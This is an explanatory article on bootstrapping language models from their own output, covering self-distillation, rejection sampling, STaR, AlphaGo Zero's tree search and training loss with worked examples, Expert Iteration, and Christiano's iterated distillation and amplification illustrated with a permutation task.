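# Bootstrapping language model competence from self-generated data through amplification and tree search

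## How a model can be trained on its own output

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train these models on very large amounts of human writing. Bootstrapping a language model means training it further on text it produced itself, usually after some procedure has improved or sorted that text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for interest in this method. Expert-written training data is expensive and hard to produce in quantity. And once a model does a task about as well as its supervisors, their feedback may hold too little information to improve it further.

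### The model as a policy

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In a worked example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so for any text the model outputs 32,000 probabilities that sum to one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

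In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model is a policy. We write π for the policy and π(a | s) for the probability of token a after text s.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the training text more probable. For a text of T tokens it minimises

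Loss = −[log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_T | s_T)],

where s_t is everything before token a_t. Fine-tuning runs this same calculation on a much smaller set of texts that somebody has chosen, for instance questions followed by good answers. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true. Fine-tune on wrong answers and wrong answers become more probable, so everything hangs on what goes into the set.

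In reinforcement learning, each of the model's own attempts gets a score, called the reward. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and, in most versions, those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

### The loop

Start with a policy π₀ and a stock of problems. Amplification is any procedure that calls the model many times to get a better answer than one call gives. It might draw sixteen answers and keep the best, search through partial solutions, or split a question into smaller ones. Call the amplified policy A(π₀). Running it on the problems yields training episodes, meaning complete records such as a solved problem or a finished game. An evaluator (a program, a trained model, a person or the model itself) decides which episodes to keep, and those form a set D₀. Distillation then fine-tunes the model on D₀, so that it gives directly the kind of answer that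 the slower process produced. The result is π₁, and the next round begins from there:

π_t → A(π_t) → D_t → π_{t+1}

If distillation works well, one call to the distilled model π₁ does roughly what many calls to π₀ did, so the next round of amplification, A(π₁), starts from a stronger model. AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing itself, used this kind of loop with tree search as the amplifier. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), proposed by Paul Christiano, alternates the same two steps but is also meant to preserve the intended goals as capability grows.

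The term "self-improvement" can mislead because Yang and colleagues apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human work, even one that relies on outside verifiers or a separate teacher model. In the narrower case of a closed loop, the model being trained supplies all the answers, judgements and feedback, with no outside signal.

### A model that writes short stories

In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2022) describes a simple version. A model generates short-story prompts, writes the stories, and is then trained on them. This repeats until the stories are very good. Would this lead to arbitrarily large gains in capability?

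harsimony guessed that a model wouldn't improve by training on its own stories if nobody selects among them. The new stories are about as good as those the model already produced, so training on them reinforces what it already does. It might get slightly better at stories by specialising in them, and worse at unrelated tasks.

A short calculation supports the guess. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, consider a model that gives each possible next token v a probability p(v). Draw tokens with exactly those probabilities and fine-tune on them. Token v turns up with frequency p(v), and each time it moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(v), the one that makes v more probable. The average movement is

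Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇(Σ p(v)) = ∇1 = 0.

Because the probabilities always sum to one, the updates from different samples cancel on average. A real run has finitely many samples, so the parameters still fluctuate, but in no particular direction.

The cancellation occurs only when samples are drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities, and the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues deliberately breaks that condition. They changed the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and cut off the least likely tokens. They then drew one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned the model on all of them without checking whether they were correct. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the share of problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on its first try rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the temperature of the original model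 without retraining reached at most 43.5%. Even when they chose settings so extreme that about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, fine-tuning raised the score to 48.1%.

So a model can learn from unselected output, provided that the sampling rule has already reshaped it. Much of the text in that last run was gibberish, so the gain can hardly have come from good solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a change in the model's token probabilities. In their account, fine-tuning suppresses stray tokens where the code allows only one sensible continuation, which makes it safer to sample more freely where several would work. They describe this as releasing capability that the model already had.

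With selection, harsimony expected much more. The model has to produce good stories often enough, and the filter has to recognise them. The filter then also sets the ceiling, because progress stops once it can no longer tell a very good story from a merely good one. (The writer Gwern replied that the better thing to ask is where new information enters the loop.)

### What selection does, in numbers

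Patel describes the plainest form of selection, rejection sampling: draw several answers to each prompt, rank them, keep the best and fine-tune on those. Take a model that solves 20% of problems of some kind, and suppose for now that every problem is equally hard for it, so that each try succeeds with probability 0.2. The chance that 16 independent tries all fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. The chance of at least one right answer is

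1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%.

Suppose a model makes 16 independent attempts at each of 1,000 problems, with a 20% chance of success each time. About 3,200 of the 16,000 attempts will be right, covering about 972 problems. An exact checker, which applies fixed rules without error, can identify the correct attempts. Keeping one per problem gives a training set of about 972 correct solutions, compared with about 200 from a single pass. The model writes all of these solutions, and the checker only marks each attempt right or wrong.

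Without the checker, picking one attempt per problem at random gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. Keeping all 16,000 attempts makes the set larger but no more accurate than the model, since 80% of them are wrong too.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this. In their set-up a model produces K samples, and somebody picks one, favouring samples x with a high reward r(x). The next model trains only on the picks. When K is very large and the new model fits the picks perfectly, each output's probability changes by a simple factor:

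new probability of x = old probability of x × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^{r}).

Outputs with above-average e^{r} become more likely, and the rest become less likely. For any K, the average of e^{r} rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^{r}, divided by its maximum. The guaranteed gain is zero when K = 1, which means no selection, or when all the outputs are equally good. When answers are simply right or wrong, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.16 at 20%, 0.25 at 50%, and zero at 0% or 100%, so selection cannot help on problems the model always fails or always solves. A drawback is that the variance of the reward shrinks toward zero over the rounds, and the model's outputs lose some of their variety.

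The 97% is optimistic because real problems are not equally hard. If a 20% average means that the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, then 16 tries still solve 20%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that in less extreme cases, the chance that every try fails on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over many problems improves more slowly because a few very hard ones hold it back. Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues' model solved 18.3% of the hard problems in one try and 31.1% within five, whereas equal difficulty would predict about 64% within five.

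Repeated sampling can still help a model solve many more problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues from GitHub and checked the attempts with the projects' own tests. The share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, from precision, the ability to find that answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. But with no program to check the answers, they had to choose a final one by majority vote or with a trained reward model, and the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50%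 to 41.41%. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a right answer that neither method could find. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formal proof that sampling makes a useful candidate increasingly likely to appear but does not by itself identify it.

The strictness of the filter matters for retraining too. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained models on their own code, with 67 samples in each version of the training set. After training on code that had passed a lenient filter, the model performed the same as the baseline, and only code that had passed a strict filter improved it. With so few samples, this is better evidence that strictness can determine whether retraining helps than of how much it usually matters.

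In some recent work, the model filters its own answers for training. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, science and coding from sampling several answers per question, having the model check them strictly, and fine-tuning it on those that pass. It also warns that such training can reinforce the model's systematic mistakes, as one would expect if errors in the answers and in the checks have the same cause.

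### STaR, the loop applied to written reasoning

The early form of the loop for reasoning in words is STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a large set of questions with final answers but no worked solutions, plus about ten examples with the reasoning written out. They call such a piece of reasoning a rationale. Each round goes as follows:

1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question.
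2. Keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and have it write a rationale leading there. Keep those that succeed, and delete the hint from the record.
4. Fine-tune the original model, rather than the latest one, on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

With plain selection, a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. The third step, called rationalization, addresses this by giving the model the answer and letting it work backwards, so that hard problems can also enter the set.

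The main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, and the model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown worked examples, no fine-tuning | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on final answers only | 60.0% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on final answers only | 73.0% |

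The second and fourth rows make the fairest comparison because both methods used the same model and answer key. STaR ended up training on only 86.7% of the questions but scored 12.5 points higher. It also trained on reasoning text, nearly all of which the model had written itself. On grade-school mathematics problems, STaR again beat direct fine-tuning, but from a low baseline, scoring 10.7% against 5.8%.

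Zelikman and colleagues point out that the filter amounts to a rough form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. It discards failed attempts, which Patel considers a drawback of rejection sampling in general because the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

STaR also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not bootstrap itself even on addition. Another weakness is that STaR checks only the final answer. With five choices, a guess is right about one time in five, and the bad reasoning that came before it then enters the training set. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, more of the answers were right for the wrong reasons. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

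That failure occurred in a six-billion-parameter model doing arithmetic with a perfect answer key. The same two questions become harder to answer when the loop runs longer and the task is less easily checked. What makes the amplified output better than the model's ordinary output, and what keeps it faithful to what people meant over many rounds?

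## How AlphaGo Zero turned search into training data

The clearest case of amplified output beating a model's ordinary output comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and trained only on games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Paul Christiano treats the program as a working example of amplification followed by distillation.

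### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to move, and gives two outputs. The first is the policy p, which lists 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second is the value function v, which is a learned estimate of the game's outcome from the current position. It runs from −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) to +1 (that player will certainly win).

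The program spends about 0.4 seconds on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. MCTS grows a tree of possible continuations and favours branches that have scored well or had few visits. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that this looked strange when it appeared in 2006, because researchers had grown up with the principle that a search must try every move. MCTS deliberately leaves moves out, but it worked much better in Go.

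For every move a from a position, the tree stores a prior P(a), a visit count N(a) and an average value Q(a). AlphaGo Zero builds the tree through repeated simulations, each with three steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, then do the same from the next position, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: run the network once on the new position. Its p supplies the priors for the moves available there, and its v is an estimate of who is winning.
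3. Backup: carry v back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the estimates that have come back through it. The sign of v flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

Earlier Go programs ended each simulation with a rollout, which played one sampled continuation to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero uses its network's value estimate, v, instead of rollouts.

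The score in the selection step comes from the PUCT rule:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result the search has found for the move so far. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, proportional to the prior P(a), so the search starts with the moves the network rates most likely. Dividing by 1 + N(a) shrinks the bonus each time the search tries the move. The square root grows with every simulation from that position, which slowly raises the bonus of any move the search has passed over. The constant c sets how much the search explores. After enough visits, the bonus becomes small and the search chooses moves mainly by Q(a).

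### A small tree worked by hand

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1, and Q is 0 for a move with no visits, as in AlphaGo Zero. The values in the last column are invented and are from the viewpoint of the player choosing between A, B and C. In the first simulation every score is zero, so the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest prior.

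| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | +0.4 |
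| 9 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B | +0.4 |

The first simulation of A returns +0.1, a slightly favourable position. The second goes one move deeper, to the opponent's most likely reply, where the network estimates −0.3, so A's average falls to −0.1. In the fourth row, A's score is −0.1 + 0.6 × √3 / 3 ≈ 0.25, while B's is 0.3 + 0.3 × √3 / 2 ≈ 0.56. B stays ahead through the tenth simulation, but A's bonus keeps growing, and an eleventh simulation would go back to A.

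The final visit counts are 2, 8 and 0. Dividing them by ten gives the search policy, π = (0.2, 0.8, 0). The search has changed the ratio of A's probability to B's from the network's 2:1 to 1:4.

### From visit counts to a training target

AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game this way, with a search at every turn. For each turn it stores the position and π. Once the game is over it adds z, which is +1 if the player to move at that turn went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

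loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The last term, with λ = 0.0001, penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. The middle term has the same form as a language model's loss, except that its target is spread over several moves rather than being a single token.

In the example, the middle term starts at 1.07, and its minimum is 0.50, reached when p equals π. A network of this kind computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is p − π, here (0.4, −0.5, 0.1). One full step against that slope changes p from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.41, 0.50, 0.09). Real updates are smaller and change parameters that the network uses for every position, but the direction is the same. After enough updates, the next search in a position like this one starts with B and can use its simulations to explore what happens after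 B.

The first term trains the value function. If v is 0.1 and the player wins, the squared error is 0.81 and training raises v; if the player loses, the error is 1.21 and training lowers it. A single game is weak evidence of a position's value, since a blunder fifty moves later may have decided the result. Over many games, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result. For a position that leads to a win 70% of the time, that average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

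To keep the games varied, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to visit counts, then always plays the most visited one. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. If all the noise in the example fell on C, its prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.325, and the search would soon visit it.

Later in 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

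### Why the targets are better than the first guess

The priors come from one pass of the network over one position. The visit counts draw on many passes over later positions, which are usually easier to assess and include those after the opponent's best replies. This is how the search in the example found the problem with A. The game result z improves on v because it comes from the rules of Go rather than the network's own estimate. Since the moves in the game were chosen with search, v also learns to predict how positions turn out under stronger play than the network could manage alone.

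This also explains how the loop can start from nothing, since even random games have real winners. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the system in 2026, explained the process on the Dwarkesh Podcast that May. When the board is almost full, it is fairly easy to tell who is ahead, so the value function becomes accurate there first. Searches from somewhat earlier positions reach those endings and use their estimates, so accuracy spreads from the end of the game toward the middle.

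Jang also described the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Suppose two equally strong players meet in 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single clever move. A simple form of reinforcement learning would make all the winner's moves more probable, although only one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning from and the rest are noise that training has to average away. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem when training its policy because the search supplies a better target at every turn, in lost games as well as won ones. It uses the final result only to train the value function.

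### When the search makes things worse

π is usually better than p, but Jang is clear that this is a rule of thumb. One way it can fail is through a bad value function. Suppose that B in the example loses by force, so the network's estimates of +0.4 are wrong. The visit counts would still be 2, 8 and 0, and training would push the policy toward the losing move. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

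Actual results can repair the damage. When the program plays B, it loses, so z is −1, v falls, and later searches favor B less. But this only works if games are played to the end. Jang described a run going wrong because the players always resign early. The training data then no longer contains late positions, the value function becomes less accurate on them, and the errors propagate up the tree in every search. As a remedy, he suggested forbidding resignation in 10% of games. Silver and colleagues did this to check that fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable.

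The search can also be too short. After ten simulations C has no visits, so its target probability is zero, and training will lower C's probability even though the search never tried it. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, C would get its first visit on the 24th simulation. A ten-simulation search would therefore miss C even if C were the winning move.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement when simulations are few, and describes a variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, that addresses this. It draws a random set of candidate moves, divides the simulations between them and repeatedly drops the weaker candidates. It also builds its training target from value estimates, using the value network to estimate unvisited moves like C. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a proof of improvement is unusual for MCTS, since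 most forms of it are heuristics. Gumbel AlphaZero's proof assumes the value estimates are correct, so improvement is not guaranteed when the value function is bad.

### The training runs and their results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move. If a game averages 200 moves, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulations. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played a 400-game match against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%. If the two were equally strong, the newest network would pass this test about 2% of the time. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

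A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, or 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move and rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, same method but started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
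| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

The bottom row shows how much playing strength training distilled into the network itself. Using a single pass per move and no lookahead, the network plays almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which beat a champion in 2015 with a full search running on 176 graphics processors.

The gap between the top and bottom rows measures how much search amplifies the network. Taken literally, a difference of 2,130 Elo points means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search. So after 40 days the network was still far weaker than its own search, though the tournament searches ran over ten times longer than the 0.4-second searches used in training.

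Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. It was also better at predicting who would win professional games. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Surprisingly, it learned about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

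### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently arrived at the same scheme in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it Expert Iteration. A slow "expert", the tree search, finds good moves, and a fast "apprentice", the neural network, learns to imitate them and then guides the expert's next search. How fast the apprentice learns depends on how much better the expert is and how much of that advantage the apprentice picks up.

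They used 9×9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. They had about 100,000 times less computation than DeepMind, but their results are especially useful because they measured distillation and amplification separately.

The first expert was plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move, random rollouts and no network. After training on its searches, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching, so the distillation lost essentially no playing strength. The apprentice's probabilities then guided a new search of the same size, and this second expert won 97% of its games against the first. Calling the network doubled the time per search, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%, so the extra time explains very little of the gain.

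Anthony and colleagues also tested whether the visit counts carry information that the chosen move alone does not. They trained one network to predict only the move the search picked and another to match the full counts. The two were about equally good at predicting the search's moves, but the one trained on counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, the counts reflect this, so the network is penalized little for confusing them and can be more accurate where the choice of move matters.

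They also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, which, like the method in Jang's example, makes the winning side's moves more probable. Both started from the same network, but Expert Iteration learned stronger play faster and improved steadily in every run. The final program, which also had a value function, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations. MoHex 1.0 is a former champion Hex program with a hand-built theorem prover.

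### Trading training for search

If a network can learn from the results of search, a developer can choose how to divide computation between training and search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had saved copies play while searching 1 to 512 positions per move.

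Each tenfold increase in training computation let the player search about 15 times less and play equally well. For example, a player that needed to search 150 positions per move would need to search only about 10 after ten times as much training. This reduction continues until the player searches a single position per move.

Jones found this surprising at first, because search seemed to take so much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But training happens once, and a player has to search again at every move. Which takes less compute overall depends on how many games the player will play.

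Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation until play was close to perfect. A player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that a very crude model gives the same figure. In this model, each side draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the side with the highest number wins. He treats the agreement as a coincidence until somebody tests it in other games.

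These results are for small boards. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar curves to the games Connect Four and Pentago. If the curves also hold for Go, a network up to 100 times larger would have made AlphaGo Zero stronger for the same training time, but nobody had checked this.

Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had about $10,000 in donated computing for his rebuild, and spent some $4,000 of it on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run. He puts the original effort at millions of dollars, and said that catching up costs far less than being first. The comparison overstates the savings, however, because Jang's program trained against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program from 2020, and so had an expert opponent from the start. When he recorded the interview, he was still testing whether his set-up could learn from scratch.

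### What Go supplies

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it did not start from nothing. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it, including the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. The loop also depends on four features of the game itself:

- A program can run the rules exactly. Every simulation needs to know which position follows from which move, and in Go the answer is certain and costs almost nothing to compute.
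- The set of moves is finite. With at most 362 options, the network can give each one a probability, and the search can return to the same move often enough for its average to mean something. Jang doubts that PUCT suits language, where a search would hardly ever draw the same continuation twice.
- Every game has a definite result. It ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves at the latest, and a short calculation gives the winner. Nobody has to train a judge.
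- The opponent is always about as strong as the player. Self-play keeps the success rate near 50%, where, as with selected answers, results carry the most information.

Training a player only against its current self has a known weakness. The player may learn tricks that work only against that opponent, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests keeping older versions as extra opponents. Silver and colleagues did not see this problem, and neither did Anthony and colleagues in Hex. Anthony and colleagues credit the search, which considers several replies to each move and so prepares the player for more than one opponent.

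When people play Go, they stop once the outcome is clear and agree on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on. A program can't rely on such an agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive, although its official matches used Chinese rules. If a game stops early, the two methods can disagree about who won. Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the public code for his rebuild, that his best model "plays OK" but misjudges which groups of stones are alive, and he blames the scoring rules it trained on. The program learned a slightly different game from the one people play, even though its training games were scored without error.

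## Amplification by splitting questions into smaller ones

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but no such rules determine which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Building one and waiting ten years to see how it turned out would be far too slow for training a model, and a long design document may be more than one expert can judge well. Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) for questions like this. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method, using the transit designs as an example, and tests it on five small problems.

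### How the proposal works

A person, H, receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model, X, answer those, and H combines the answers. For the transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. "Which is more useful?" splits again, into which routes and which groups of passengers each design serves well. Developers then train X to give, in one step, the answer that H and the copies reached together. If A[n] is the model after n rounds, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as

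A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the cycle repeats. If H asks three sub-questions each time, then after ten rounds one call to X ideally stands in for a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process, with perfect imitation and unlimited training, as an endless tree of people consulting people. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

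The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, without the internal politics of a human organization.

The method has no reward function, so it needs H to define what a good answer is. For example, someone has to decide how to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgements from how H combines the answers, as it also becomes more capable.

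### One question through two rounds

One of the 2018 tasks is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take this one:

1→4, 2→7, 3→1, 4→6, 5→2, 6→8, 7→3, 8→5

The question is where 3 ends up after five steps, written σ⁵(3). H can look up single steps but leaves longer chains to X. To answer, H asks X where 3 ends up after two steps, asks X for the position two steps after that, and looks up the last step.

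In round one, X is untrained, so its answers are random. H asks for σ²(3) and X answers 7. H asks for σ²(7) and X answers 2. H then looks up σ(2) and gives the result, 7, as the final answer, which is wrong. But the pool of questions also contains σ²(3), which H can answer without X by looking up σ(3) = 1 and then σ(1) = 4. Distillation trains X on all these answers. The answers for long chains are mostly noise, but those for two steps are always right, so X learns to take two steps at once.

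In round two, H asks for σ²(3) again and X answers 4. H then asks for σ²(4), X answers 8, and H looks up σ(8), which is 5. This time the combined answer is right. Distillation trains X to answer 5 directly when asked for σ⁵(3), and in the next round H can combine five-step answers to take ten or eleven steps.

The reach roughly doubles each round, from 3 steps to 7, 15, 31 and 63, so five rounds cover the whole task. The researchers kept drawing new permutations, so X could not memorise answers and had to learn to work them out.

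### The 2018 experiments

In the actual experiments, four processes ran in parallel instead of in separate rounds. H answered questions with X's help, and the software recorded each decision. A second model, H′, learned to imitate those decisions. H′ took over H's role and, with X, answered far more questions than H could have. X trained on those answers. H′ only had to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes much less data than learning to solve the whole task.

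H was also not a person. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program for each task:

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k steps, for k up to 63? | Go half the way, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Evaluate the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
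| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is x from y in a network of 64 points? | Find the first step toward y, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |

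The same kind of model, trained for comparison by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, learned all five tasks. Amplification did too, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. For the full questions, amplification needed none. It used only correct lookups at the bottom of the decomposition and the 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task in the table.

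These tasks have known answers, whereas IDA is for tasks that don't, so matching supervised learning was the best result anyone could expect. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. They used a program to split permutations in half, which doesn't test whether people can split real questions or whether a model could learn people's messier way of splitting them. The researchers also chose a pool of training questions that covered every sub-question that would come up. For transit systems, someone would have to work out what that pool should contain.

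Distillation discards the tree of subquestions and trains X only on the answers, so X may reach them by a completely different method from H's. This helps speed, because following H's splits literally would be inefficient on all five tasks, but it also means that nobody has inspected the method X ends up using.

### How errors multiply

In these experiments, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several sub-answers to be right at once.

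Suppose an answer depends on 20 sub-answers, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

To get the whole answer right 95% of the time, each sub-answer would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Errors also build up over rounds. In the permutation task, each question needs two answers from the level below. If distillation copies 99% of answers correctly at every level, accuracy at one level is 0.99 times the square of accuracy at the level below. Accuracy then falls from 99% at the first level to 0.99³¹, or about 73%, at the fifth.

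Training can undo some of this. If the right answer comes up 36% of the time and the wrong ones are spread over dozens of alternatives, the right answer is still the most common, and a model trained on enough such examples will rank it first. But if the amplified system makes the same mistake every time, nothing in the training data distinguishes that mistake from a correct answer.

Repeating questions reduces accidental errors. Asking each of the 20 sub-questions three times and taking the majority answer makes each one right 99.3% of the time and all 20 right 86% of the time, but takes 60 calls. A reliable checker is more efficient. With a perfect checker and one retry for each wrong answer, all 20 are right 95% of the time, using about 21 calls plus the checking. If the checker misses one error in five, all 20 are right 79% of the time.

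The voting figure assumes that the copies make different mistakes, which is doubtful when they are all the same model. If the copies share half of their errors, voting raises 36% to only about 58%. If they share all of them, voting doesn't help.

The 2018 shortest-path program used both remedies. When X proposed a next step, H tested whether that point was a neighbour and returned a question mark if it wasn't. H also compared two candidate steps and kept the closer one. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for chains of tasks. A tool rejects a wrong answer and allows one more attempt, and a fresh copy of the model takes over the next task only after a correct answer. Such tests are easy for a network of points or a task with a known answer, but it is much harder to define a failed test for a claim like "this design serves elderly passengers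 better".

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) treats the Go program as a proof of concept for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, the human H and copies of the model X take the place of tree search. Each improvement in the policy also improves the slower process it learns from, so its training target keeps changing.

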